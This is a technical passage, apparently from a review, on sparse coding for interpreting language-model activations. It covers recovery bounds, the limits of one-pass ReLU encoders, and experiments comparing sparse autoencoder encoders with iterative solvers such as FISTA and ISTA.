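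*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a stronger condition than uniqueness, one that makes the true code easy to find. If the constant of order 2*k* is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the true code has the smallest L1 norm of all codes that reproduce the activation. Finding it is a convex problem called basis pursuit, the limit of the lasso as the penalty goes to zero. With noisy activations, the error stays in proportion to the noise. Random dictionaries meet the condition with high probability once *n* reaches a constant multiple of *k* log(*m*/*k*). Doubling the number of atoms adds only about 0.7*k* dimensions, times the same constant, to this requirement.

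Basis pursuit is a nonlinear method. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a linear method needs. They give each feature a probe vector, whose inner product with the activation must come within ε of the feature's true weight. This has to hold for every *k*-sparse code with weights between −1 and 1. They proved that, for a fixed ε,

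$$n = O(k^2 \log m) \ \text{ is enough, and } \ n = \Omega\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \ \text{ is necessary.}$$

The first half can be proved by taking unit-length atoms whose pairwise inner products are all below ε/*k* and using the atoms themselves as probes. Each active atom then adds less than ε/*k* of interference, so *k* of them add less than ε. Random directions have inner products this small once *n* is around *k*² log *m*/ε².

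The second half is harder because a probe can differ from its atom. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. A cat probe perpendicular to the happy direction still recovers "cat" without interference from "happy", so overlap between atoms does not by itself imply an error. Garg and colleagues instead study the matrix of inner products between all probes and atoms. Its rank is at most *n*, and a theorem of Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If *n* is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some feature has at least 2*k* such partners. At least *k* of them interfere with the same sign, and an input that activates those *k* pushes the error above ε.

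Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply both formulas to an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

These figures are a rough guide, since the unknown constants in both bounds are set to 1. The example also falls outside the range of the lower bound, which Garg and colleagues prove only for ε above √5·*k*^1.5/√*m*. Here that is about 2.2, which is too large a tolerance to be useful for weights between −1 and 1. The theorem covers a tolerance of one half only above 20 million features. At that size the same formulas give about 1,200 and 26,500 dimensions, so the gap is still large. The gap depends much more on *k* than on the number of features. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in *k* around log *m*,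 which is 14 for a million features. The linear formula then gives about 830 dimensions, well below 4,096.

### Why no ReLU encoder recovers every code

O'Neill and colleagues prove that no encoder of the form ReLU(*Wx*) outputs the correct code for every activation in a setting that compressed sensing can solve. In this setting, the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, codes have up to *k* active atoms with *k* at least 2, and *n* is at least *k* log(*m*/*k*) but smaller than *m*.

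The proof looks at the matrix *C* = *WD*. Its entry *c*ᵢⱼ is the score that atom *i* receives when atom *j* is present with weight 1. *C* has *m* rows and *m* columns, but its rank is at most *n* because every score depends on the *n*-dimensional activation. For non-negative codes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take an activation that contains only atom *i*, with weight *a*. The encoder must output *a* for atom *i*, so *c*ᵢᵢ = 1. It must output zero for every other atom, so all off-diagonal entries are zero or negative.
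2. Add atom *j* with weight *b*. Scores are additive, so atom *i* now scores *a* + *b c*ᵢⱼ. The correct output is still *a*, so *c*ᵢⱼ = 0.
3. Repeat this for all pairs. Every off-diagonal entry is zero, and *C* is the identity matrix, which has rank *m*.
4. But the rank of *C* is at most *n*, which is smaller than *m*. No such encoder exists.

O'Neill and colleagues also allow negative weights and require the encoder to recover only their absolute values, but the same contradiction follows. In the example of three atoms in a plane, the atoms sum to zero, so the three scores in any row of *C* also sum to zero, whatever the encoder weights. Exact recovery would need the first row to be (1, 0, 0), which sums to 1.

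The second step explains why the ReLU doesn't help. The ReLU can remove negative interference on an absent atom by setting its score to zero, but it passes a present atom's score through unchanged, interference included. JumpReLU and TopK encoders do the same with the scores they select, so the argument also applies to them when the active weights can vary.

O'Neill and colleagues state without proof that the theorem extends to encoders with a bias. The same steps prove this for a ReLU encoder. A bias adds the same constant to atom *i*'s score whether or not atom *j* is present, so *c*ᵢⱼ must still be zero. The bias can't be positive, or atom *i* would appear active when only atom *j* is present. Because the bias is zero or negative, the diagonal entries must be at least 1, and *C* again has rank *m*.

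The theorem rules out exact recovery of all codes, a standard that an encoder fails if it returns 1.01 instead of 1 on even a single activation. Whether one pass can find the support matters more, because a least-squares refit can easily correct errors in the weights once the support is right.

### When one threshold finds the right support

One pass cannot find every support if active weights can be arbitrarily small. Suppose atom *j* is present with weight *b*, and atom *i* is either absent or present with a tiny weight. Atom *i*'s score is almost the same in both cases, yet it must be above the threshold in one and not in the other. This can hold for every *b* only if atom *j* has no effect on atom *i*'s score, which leads to the same contradiction in rank.

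A lower limit on the active weights changes this. Let *z*_min be the smallest weight an active atom can have. Vompa gives a sufficient condition for a single threshold to separate present atoms from absent ones:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{absent}} + \varepsilon_{\text{present}} < z_{\min}$$

Let ε_absent be the largest interference on any absent atom and ε_present the largest on any present atom. Any threshold between ε_absent and *z*_min − ε_present separates present atoms from absent ones, and a ReLU encoder can implement it as a negative bias.

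The simplest case is a dictionary of binary features, whose weights are always 0 or 1. If interference stays below one half, a threshold of one half finds every support. Replacing the ReLU with a step function then gives the exact code, even though there are more atoms than dimensions. The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues doesn't apply because the output is no longer the score. Garg and colleagues proved that order *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough for this. They also proved that a bias and an increasing activation function can't substantially lower the requirement if the encoder has to work for every binary code. Some feature would still have *k* partners that all interfere in the same direction.

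Such a coincidence is rare in a typical activation. Vompa fixes one support, draws the atoms at random and asks how likely a failure is. Interference from different atoms then varies in sign and partly cancels, so its typical size grows with √*k* instead of *k*. Without noise, all errors stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The required number of dimensions grows in proportion to *k*, as it does for basis pursuit, but the constants are large. For a million binary features with 100 active, a tolerance of one half and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions.

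With 4,096 dimensions, one threshold would therefore probably make some mistakes, but perhaps only a few. Interference in this example is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. An encoder that projects onto random atoms and keeps the 100 highest scores would get about 97 of them right if every active weight were 1. If the active weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would get only about 64 right and would miss mostly weak atoms. So the accuracy of one pass depends heavily on how much feature strengths vary.

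Earlier research had already proved positive results for shallow autoencoders. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders*, showed that a ReLU layer finds the right support with high probability if its weights are close to a true dictionary of nearly perpendicular atoms. Active weights must lie in a range from *a* to *b*, with *a* not too small compared with *b*. The layer subtracts the bias

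$$2\,\bar z\,k\left(\delta + \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where *z̄* is the average active weight, δ measures how far the encoder's weights are from the atoms, and μ/√*n* limits the overlap between atoms. This is twice the largest interference to expect on average. Recovery can fail only if the active weights add up to more than twice their expected total, and the probability of that is at most exp(−2*k z̄*²/(*b* − *a*)²). With 10 active weights between 0.5 and 1.5 that average 1, this is about two in a billion.

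The proof also needs assumptions about how features occur together. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), which presents the same theorem, assumes that the strengths of active features are uncorrelated for every possible support. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) reuses the probability bound for non-negative codes. With *a* again denoting the smallest active weight, present atoms score above *a*/2 and absent ones below *a*/4 with high probability, so a threshold between these values can separate them.

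O'Neill and colleagues reply that these results don't contradict their theorem. The earlier proofs start from an encoder already close to the true dictionary and show that it succeeds on most codes from a given distribution, often only approximately. Their theorem concerns exact recovery of every sparse code. The reply is correct, but it limits what the theorem can explain. An encoder can be inexact and still find nearly all the right atoms, so the contradiction in rank does not explain why an autoencoder might perform poorly on ordinary activations.

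### The probability that a feature is present

Vafaii and colleagues study a different target, using a model in which each atom is either present with weight 1 or absent, independently of the others and with a known prior probability. The activation is the sum of the present atoms plus Gaussian noise. Because of the noise, the best possible answer is often a probability instead of a definite code.

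Their Proposition 4.1 concerns an atom *i* that is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom. No weights *w*, bias *b* and scalar function *f* satisfy

$$f(w^\top x + b) = p(z_i = 1 \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The function *f* can be anything, so a better activation function doesn't solve the problem.

With two atoms, the proof is short. It follows how the log-odds of atom 1, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), change as the activation changes. With unit noise, their gradient is

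$$d_1 + \big[\,p(z_2{=}1 \mid x, z_1{=}1) - p(z_2{=}1 \mid x, z_1{=}0)\,\big]\,d_2$$

The bracket is the amount by which the presence of atom 1 changes the probability of atom 2, an effect called explaining away. It is close to zero when atom 2 is clearly present or clearly absent, and larger when atom 2 is in doubt. The gradient therefore points in different directions for different activations. But the gradient of a function of *w*ᵀ*x* always lies along *w*, so the two gradients can't be equal everywhere.

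The proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, as well as BatchTopK encoders that use a fixed threshold after training, because they all compute each weight from one projection of the activation. It doesn't cover TopK encoders, where an atom's output also depends on whether its score is among the *k* highest, and therefore on the other atoms' scores. TopK may still give wrong probabilities, and it can still keep an absent atom, like atom B in the earlier example.

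Vafaii and colleagues describe their result as a generalisation of the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues. It is broader in that it allows a bias and any scalar function, and doesn't require more atoms than dimensions. It applies even to two overlapping atoms in a plane, whose weights a linear encoder could recover exactly if there were no noise. But it concerns probabilities for noisy binary features, whereas O'Neill and colleagues study exact codes with variable weights, so neither result implies the other.

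Proposition 4.1 does not establish how close one projection can come to the right probability. Vafaii and colleagues measure this in their example of rain and a sprinkler, where each cause has a prior probability of 10% and a wet roof is evidence of rain. They compare the exact probabilities with converged iterative inference and with the best single-projection encoder they could fit. The table gives the probability that the sprinkler was on, given the same wet lawn.

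| Method | Roof evidence neutral | Roof wet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Iterative inference | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Single-projection encoder | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The encoder learns a crude form of explaining away, since its fitted weights count a wet roof as evidence against the sprinkler. But a given increase in roof wetness lowers the sprinkler's score by the same amount however wet the lawn is. Iterative inference is also inexact, because it treats the two causes as independent given the evidence. Its average error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact probabilities, is 0.0085, compared with 0.0216 for the encoder.

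They also prove that iterative inference has a lower average error than any single-projection encoder, as long as the overlaps are not too strong relative to the noise. If all atoms have the same length, a length below twice the standard deviation of the noise is enough. With stronger atoms, the solver's objective can have several minima, one for each competing explanation, and the proof no longer applies. The guarantee is therefore more likely to apply to faint features than to prominent ones.

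### From the theorems to real activations

Neither theorem gives the size of the gap on a language model's activations. That depends on how many features are active, how much their strengths vary and how the model arranges their directions. Vompa's estimate for typical inputs assumes random directions, but related features such as "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions. That similarity can help an encoder when the features occur together and cause errors on an unusual combination such as Christmas in July.

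The gap should arguably be small, because the next layer of a language model typically reads an activation much as a one-pass encoder does, through a linear map followed by a nonlinear function. If the model needs a feature immediately, training should favour arrangements that let one such step detect it. O'Neill and colleagues, however, consider one-layer encoders too restrictive because activations result from many rounds of computation. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterations like those of LISTA, which would let them use features packed too densely for one step to read, but he calls the connection between his theory and actual language models speculative.

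It is also hard to tell whether a learned dictionary meets the conditions for recovery. Checking the restricted isometry property directly for 2,048 atoms and *k* = 10 would mean examining about 6 × 10⁴⁷ sets of 20 atoms. A faster test uses only the largest overlap between any two atoms, but it guarantees a constant below 0.41 only if that overlap is under 0.022. This is impossible for 2,048 unit-length atoms in 512 dimensions, where the largest overlap is always at least 0.038.

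Showing that a dictionary fails the condition can be much easier, because a single pair of unit-length atoms with a cosine above 0.41 pushes the constant past the limit. Basis pursuit may still work on activations that don't involve that pair, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

A dictionary can satisfy restricted isometry and still contain the wrong atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish identifying the code for a given dictionary from identifying the dictionary itself, and restricted isometry guarantees only the first.

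## Synthetic tests with the true dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues gave the true dictionary to encoders as well as a solver, mostly in tests with 16 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested up to 10,000 features but gave the true dictionary only to a solver, so their larger tests are less informative about encoders.

### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

The basic data of O'Neill and colleagues mix 3 of 16 features in 8 dimensions, so only 560 supports are possible. If every set of six atoms is linearly independent, which is almost certain for random atoms, only one code with three atoms fits an activation exactly. A program that tried all 560 supports would then recover every code.

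They compared the usual linear encoder with a multilayer encoder, which adds a hidden layer of up to 1,024 units. The multilayer encoder also runs in one pass, but its final scores are not a linear function of the activation, so the proof that a linear encoder must fail on some codes doesn't apply to it.

In the known-codes setting, they trained each encoder to maximise the cosine similarity between its output and the true code. This setting uses no dictionary, so a solver can't be run in it. The widest multilayer encoder reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the linear encoder, but multilayer encoders still scored only about 0.6. Nelson and colleagues draw a similar lesson from LISTA, where Gregor and LeCun needed a specialised recurrent network even though they could train it on codes from an exact solver.

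In the known-dictionary setting, each encoder outputs a code, the true dictionary turns it into a reconstruction, and training reduces the squared reconstruction error without using the true codes. Inference-time optimisation instead starts from the linear encoder's output and lowers the lasso objective for each activation separately. The multilayer encoders ended with an MCC nearly 10% higher than the linear encoder's, and a hidden layer of 32 units did about as well as one of 256. Inference-time optimisation had the highest MCC, at around 0.75.

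This order agrees with the theory, but 0.75 is far from the perfect score that an exhaustive search would get. Part of the shortfall may come from the solver. O'Neill and colleagues used plain gradient descent and write that methods such as matching pursuit might have done better. The solver's score also rose in steps during the run. A fully converged lasso solver gives the same answer from any starting point, so theirs may often have stopped before converging.

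Negative weights may also have lowered the encoders' scores. Half of the weights drawn from a normal distribution are negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot output them. Even if such an encoder recovered every positive weight exactly and output zero otherwise, its MCC on these data would be only 0.73. This may explain part of the solver's lead, so the size of the gap is less informative than its direction.

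### More features and unequal frequencies

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the known-codes test with 500,000 examples and 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 features active at a time. The multilayer encoders again beat the linear one, by a slightly larger margin. They did not test inference-time optimisation in this run, so the results don't show how either type of encoder compares with a solver at this size.

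They also made some features more common than others, with frequency and strength following a Zipf distribution with exponent 1 (roughly proportional to one over the feature's rank). The methods ranked much the same, but the scores rose. Multilayer encoders reached about 0.8 with known codes, and the best MCC with the known dictionary was about 0.85. The solver's score dropped partway through the run, then recovered.

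In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, unequal features lowered scores only when the methods also had to learn the dictionary, so the added difficulty seems to lie in dictionary learning. They conclude that unequal features make sparse inference harder, but their results with the true dictionary suggest the opposite.

### Combinations missing from training

These tests draw training and test data from the same distribution, so they can't show whether an encoder would fail on an unusual combination of features, such as Christmas in July. A compositional shift tests for this by using only features seen in training but combining some of them for the first time.

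Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions. At most two features are active at once, with weights between 0 and 1. The training data combine features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, while the test data combine features 1 and 3. The task is to decide whether the weight of feature 1 is above one half.

Suppose the atoms are 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example, but atom 1 has length 2 and the others have length 1. Then

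$$\tfrac{1}{2}d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$$

A linear classifier can be perfect on the training data. It has to ignore feature 2, because feature 1 always occurs with varying amounts of it, and this fixes the direction that the classifier reads. But along that direction, atom 3 counts as minus one half of atom 1. The classifier's estimate of feature 1 is therefore

$$z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_3$$

This did no harm in training, because feature 3 never occurred with feature 1 and could only lower an estimate that was already zero. It causes errors on the new combination. If both weights are 0.8, the estimate for feature 1 is 0.4, and the classifier wrongly classifies feature 1 as below one half.

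It misses half of the cases in which feature 1 is above one half and has no false positives, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The accuracy depends on the angles between the atoms. It is 91% if atoms 2 and 3 are each 100 degrees from atom 1, and 64% if they are each 150 degrees from it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derived the accuracy as a function of the angles and confirmed it with simulations.

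A solver with the true dictionary doesn't have this problem. The three pairs of atoms divide the plane into three wedges, and every activation lies in one of them. With non-negative weights, only one pair of atoms can reproduce an activation inside a given wedge. The solver finds that pair from the activation and the dictionary alone, so its answer doesn't depend on which pairs occurred in training.

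They then tested whether a stronger encoder would be enough. A standard sparse autoencoder did poorly even on familiar combinations, so they added a hidden layer of 256 units to its encoder. The new encoder recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly but got the new one completely wrong, assigning each of its activations to a pair of features from the training data.

This autoencoder learned its own dictionary, but that probably didn't cause the failure, since all three features occur in the training data and the encoder recovered them almost perfectly there. The encoder fails because these inputs are unlike those it trained on. Closing the amortisation gap on the training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on other inputs.

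The example is extreme because the new combination fills a third of the plane and the training data contain no activations there. The failure would also be easy to notice. With both weights at 0.8, the best code that uses a familiar pair contains only feature 1, with a weight of 0.6, and leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained. With thousands of features, new and familiar combinations can produce much more similar activations. An encoder may then make fewer mistakes on the new ones, but those mistakes may also be harder to detect from reconstruction error.

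### From 50 to 10,000 features

The larger tests use the same idea. Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw random atoms and activate 10 features at a time, with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. The task is again to tell whether feature 1's weight is above one half. When feature 1 is active in the training data, the other nine active features come from the first half of the feature list. When it is inactive, all ten active features come from the whole list. The test set of new combinations always pairs feature 1 with nine features from the second half.

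They varied the number of features from 50 to 10,000 and set the number of dimensions by the compressed sensing formula, which gives 47 for 100 features and about 139 for 10,000. They gave FISTA the true dictionary and ran it for 100 steps on each activation. They then trained a logistic classifier on the codes of familiar combinations to predict the label. On new combinations, its accuracy was about 97% at every size, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer.

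The paper gives FISTA's lowest MCC as 0.95 in its results and 0.83 in its conclusion. These figures appear to refer to different test sets. The 0.95 comes from an experiment that measured MCC on familiar combinations, while the conclusion gives 0.83 when discussing recovery on new ones.

FISTA learns nothing from the training data, so the lower figure can't be due to unfamiliar combinations. The test sets also differ in which features are active. In the set of new combinations, feature 1 is always active and nearly half of the other features never are. A feature that never varies has no defined correlation, so the two averages can't cover the features in the same way.

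The solver also depends on a suitable penalty. In a test with 5,000 features, its MCC peaked at about 0.95 for penalties between roughly 0.1 and 0.5. Shrinkage probably explains little of the gap between 0.95 and 1, because subtracting 0.1 from every active weight and setting those below 0.1 to zero would still leave a correlation above 0.99. It is more likely that the solver selects wrong atoms or misses correct ones.

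### The transition to recovery

In another experiment, Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of dimensions while holding the number of features and the number active fixed. They used 50, 100 or 200 features, with 3, 5 or 10 active. With few dimensions, FISTA recovered the codes poorly even with the true dictionary. Past a threshold, its MCC rose sharply to nearly 1. The threshold was close to

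$$n = 2k \ln\frac{m}{k}$$

which is 30 dimensions for 5 active features out of 100, and 60 for 10 out of 200.

The geometry of the problem explains the sharp rise. The codes that reproduce a given activation form a flat space of *m* − *n* dimensions around the true code. Basis pursuit fails if moving away from the true code in some direction within this space lowers the sum of absolute weights. Each added activation dimension reduces the dimension of the space by one. Whether a direction that causes failure remains largely depends on chance when there are few features. As the number of features grows, these chance effects average out, and the probability of success rises from near 0 to near 1 over a narrower range. The transition also became sharper with more features in the experiments.

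The formula requires about 10 dimensions for 3 active features out of 16, but the basic data of O'Neill and colleagues had only 8. A lasso solver may therefore fail on those data, although an exhaustive search would succeed. Their run with 1,000 features had 200 dimensions, more than the roughly 156 that the formula requires, but it did not include a solver.

Sparse autoencoders levelled off at an MCC between 0.2 and 0.5 in the same experiment, however many dimensions they had. They had to learn their dictionaries as well as infer the codes, so this comparison mixes the two tasks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' failures to the encoder in the conference abstract, but to the dictionary in the current version of the paper. FISTA's success with the true dictionary is compatible with both explanations, because it shows that the codes are recoverable but does not measure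 how much a one-pass encoder would lose with the same dictionary.

### The linear probe and a missing comparison

The nearest thing to a one-pass encoder with privileged information in these tests is a linear probe, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained by ridge regression to predict the true codes from the activations. With 10,000 features, its MCC fell to 0.07. Almost any linear readout would do as badly. A linear map from *n* numbers can explain at most *n* features' worth of variance in total, so for *m* unrelated and equally common features the average correlation can't exceed

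$$\sqrt{n/m}$$

For 139 dimensions and 10,000 features, this is 0.12.

Yet the same probe was good at ranking new combinations by whether feature 1 was above one half. Given a random example from above one half and another from below, it scores the first higher about 93% of the time. The correlation is low because a typical feature is absent from 999 activations in 1,000, and on those the probe outputs only interference. In the ranking test, feature 1 is present in every activation, so its signal stands out from the interference.

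The probe is a poor stand-in for an autoencoder. It is supervised on the true codes, which are not available for a language model, so its good ranking doesn't mean that an unsupervised encoder would find the feature. Its low MCC also doesn't mean that one-pass encoders fail, because the probe has no threshold, and a threshold would remove most of the interference on absent features.

A rough calculation with 10,000 random unit-length atoms in 139 dimensions indicates how much this matters. The encoder is a JumpReLU that scores each activation with the true atoms and keeps scores above about 0.65. Interference has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so few absent atoms pass the threshold, but the encoder misses many weak features. Its MCC is about 0.8, compared with at least 0.95 for FISTA. Training could improve this encoder, since its rows don't have to equal the atoms. On such data, adding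 a threshold would then account for most of the difference between an MCC of 0.07 and one of 0.95, and iterating would account for a smaller part.

### How closely the data resemble real activations

Both groups' data has no noise, which helps a solver because a code with the right atoms can always fit the data perfectly. A language model's activations may contain parts that no sparse code explains, and a solver that keeps reducing the error will start using atoms to fit those parts. The number of active features is also constant within each experiment, so one penalty works for nearly every activation. On real text the number probably varies, so a penalty that suits one activation may be too strong or too weak for another.

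Random atoms are another favourable assumption because they overlap only slightly. More overlap could change the comparison in either direction. It should increase a solver's advantage, because explaining away matters most when atoms are similar, but if they are too similar, the activation no longer determines which of them is present.

O'Neill and colleagues list constant sparsity and uncorrelated features among the limitations of their data. Later studies often use the same design at a larger scale. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses up to 12,288 features, but it draws the atoms at random and activates each feature independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call the usual synthetic experiments too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. Their benchmark generates correlated features arranged in hierarchies, in which a specific feature can depend on a more general one. Vafaii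 and colleagues used it to create 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with frequencies from 0.05% to 40%, but the methods they tested also had to learn the dictionary.

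## Swapping the encoder while keeping a learned dictionary

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so someone who wants more accurate codes can take a trained autoencoder, keep its decoder as the dictionary, discard its encoder and solve for the code of each activation. This needs no new training and usually lowers the reconstruction error, but there is much weaker evidence that the new codes describe the model's features better.

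### The DeepMind experiment

In 2024, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept learned dictionaries but replaced their encoders, mainly to judge a dictionary separately from its encoder. They published this among several results that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". They took ReLU autoencoders trained on the neuron activations of a one-layer language model, each with a different L1 penalty, and ran gradient pursuit on each dictionary at a range of L0 values.

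They scored each code by loss recovered, which is 100% if the model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the original activations, and 0% if it predicts as badly as when the activations are all set to zero. For example, one of the team's autoencoders for GPT-2 XL raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while setting the activations to zero raised it above 10. The autoencoder therefore recovered about 97.5% of the loss, so small differences near the top of the scale can matter.

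At a given L0, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the encoders did. Gradient pursuit did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so the learned atoms were essential. Results were similar in larger models and at other places in the network.

They also found that the best dictionary came from an autoencoder with an L0 of 99, even when gradient pursuit used far fewer atoms. With 20 atoms per activation, a dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 beat one trained at an L0 of 20. The same was true when they used the encoder instead of gradient pursuit and kept only its highest scores. This complicates the comparison between gradient pursuit and the encoders, because each encoder used its own dictionary, whereas gradient pursuit could use the best dictionary at every L0. Some of gradient pursuit's apparent advantage at low L0 may therefore come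 from the dictionary.

The team used two further controls to test whether gradient pursuit was only correcting the encoder's weights. In one, they refitted the weights of the encoder's top *k* atoms for each activation. In the other, they learned a rescaling to undo shrinkage. They reported that gradient pursuit consistently beat both, but gave no figures. The refitting control is close to the fair test described earlier, with equal L0 and refitted weights. If gradient pursuit beats this control, it must be choosing atoms that reconstruct the activation better.

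Those atoms aren't necessarily more meaningful. For one feature, at an L0 of about 40, the encoder and gradient pursuit agreed closely when the feature was strongly active, but their weights were barely correlated when it was weakly active. The team inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability. They didn't run a systematic blind comparison, and they didn't recommend replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit.

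They also noticed that gradient pursuit almost always adds atoms nearly perpendicular to those it has already chosen, because little of the residual remains in the chosen directions. If a model represents two similar features at once, such as "Christmas" and "December", gradient pursuit may keep only one of them.

### Frozen dictionaries and known features

Loss recovered doesn't measure whether a code contains the right features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether codes did on their synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They trained several types of autoencoder on 5,000 activations with 10 active features each, froze the decoders and ran FISTA for 100 steps with a penalty of 0.1. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output gave the same result as starting from zero, as expected for a convex problem.

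With a learned dictionary, FISTA recovered the features only slightly better than the encoders did. Both had an MCC between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with at least 0.95 for FISTA with the true dictionary. Replacing the encoder with FISTA also did not consistently improve accuracy on new combinations of features.

A poorly chosen penalty could have held the solver back, so they tried values from 0.001 to 2. Most frozen dictionaries did best at about 0.5, where FISTA modestly beat the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders. With 5,000 features, the MCC figures were roughly these:

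| Inference | Autoencoder's dictionary | True dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 0.25 | No result |
| FISTA, best penalty | 0.4 | 0.95 |

The solver therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between the encoder and the best result. Even that fraction is optimistic, because choosing the best penalty required the true codes, which are unavailable for a language model.

The missing entry would show how much an encoder loses when its dictionary is correct. The rough calculation in the previous section gave about 0.8 for a simple threshold encoder using the true atoms, with 10,000 features. If that estimate is close, most of the gap on these data comes from the dictionary and a smaller part from the encoder.

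The learned atoms were far from the true ones. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between matched learned and true atoms was only 0.2 to 0.35. The compressed sensing formula gives about 124 dimensions for this case, and two random dictionaries of 5,000 atoms in that many dimensions would average about 0.3 after matching. By this measure, the autoencoders had learned almost nothing about the true directions. Unsurprisingly, a better solver didn't help, since gradient pursuit also failed with DeepMind's random dictionary.

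The small training set may be part of the cause. With 10 of 5,000 features active in each of 5,000 activations, a typical feature appears only about ten times. By comparison, Nelson and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms on 512 million tokens. But more data did not solve the problem in a smaller test with 100 features. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the training set from 100 to 100,000 activations, the ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off at an MCC of about 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU autoencoder fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

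### Wrong atoms or a wrong choice of atoms

Support precision appears to implicate the encoders as well. With 5,000 features, of which 10 were active, the encoders chose these atoms:

| Encoder | Active atoms | Support precision |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 120 | 0.009 |
| JumpReLU | About 300 | 0.005 |
| TopK | About 10 | 0.03 |

The ReLU encoder thus found about one of the ten true features, and a random choice would have given a precision of 0.002. But an atom counts as correct here only if its matched true feature is active. When the atoms point in nearly random directions, that match means little, so even a perfect solver would have low precision.

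Barin-Pacela and colleagues also refitted the weights of the encoder's chosen atoms by least squares. This lowered the MCC, which they take as confirmation that the encoder chose the wrong atoms. The test is not very informative for the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, because the refitted weights would be unreliable even if the chosen atoms included all ten true ones. In 124 dimensions, 300 atoms can typically fit any activation exactly in infinitely many ways, and 120 atoms can fit almost all of it.

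The TopK autoencoder with 100 features is a more useful case because its dictionary was good. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only about half of the atoms its encoder selected were right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that this decoder reaches an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations "on its own". A decoder can't produce codes, so this is presumably FISTA's score with the TopK dictionary. If so, FISTA's MCC is roughly double the encoder's, which was between about 0.35 and 0.45 but was measured on familiar combinations. A solver may help a great deal once the dictionary is nearly right.

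Barin-Pacela and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the encoder or the dictionary is the bottleneck. They conclude that it is the encoder when they vary the number of dimensions, although that experiment can't separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's. When they freeze the dictionary, they conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck instead. The frozen-dictionary experiment supports the claim that better inference can't compensate for bad atoms, but it doesn't show that the encoder is adequate, because no code can be right when the atoms are wrong.

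They also write in one place that the swap doesn't meaningfully improve recovery and in another that it consistently improves on the autoencoder's codes. The measured gains are small enough to explain both descriptions.

The reported results for the TopK dictionary also conflict at larger sizes. According to one figure caption, its cosine similarity is above 0.9 at every size, but according to the text, it is as low as the other dictionaries' at 5,000 features. If the caption were right, the TopK encoder's precision of 0.03 would be strong evidence against the encoder. But FISTA's low scores with the frozen dictionaries at that size fit the text better.

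### Refining the codes of real autoencoders

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more favourable conclusion about solvers, using activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They argue that several common faults of autoencoders arise because a single encoder has to serve every input. To test this, they kept the same decoder and changed only how they computed the codes, either using the encoder alone, refining its output with ISTA steps, or solving for a non-negative code from scratch. They adjusted the penalty so that all three methods gave codes of similar density.

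Besides reconstruction error, they measured three faults:

- Dead features are atoms that almost never become active.
- Feature splitting spreads one concept over several atoms. They estimated it by how much a classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, rises when it can use two features instead of one.
- Feature absorption is the problem described earlier with "short" and "starts with S".

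An online summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives these figures for the encoder alone and for the same autoencoder with ISTA refinement:

| Measure | Pythia, TopK encoder | With ISTA | Gemma, JumpReLU encoder | With ISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 1.499 | 0.087 | 0.341 | 0.236 |
| Share of dead features | 0.307 | 0.022 | 0.102 | 0.086 |
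| Splitting (gain in F1) | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Absorption rate | 0.225 | 0.134 | 0.923 | 0.000 |

Every measure improved in both models. Sun and colleagues report that the faults also eased with full replacement, and conclude that the shared encoder caused them. Since the decoder stayed the same, the improvement must come from the codes. Vafaii and colleagues nevertheless describe the results of iterative inference on language models, including these, as mixed.

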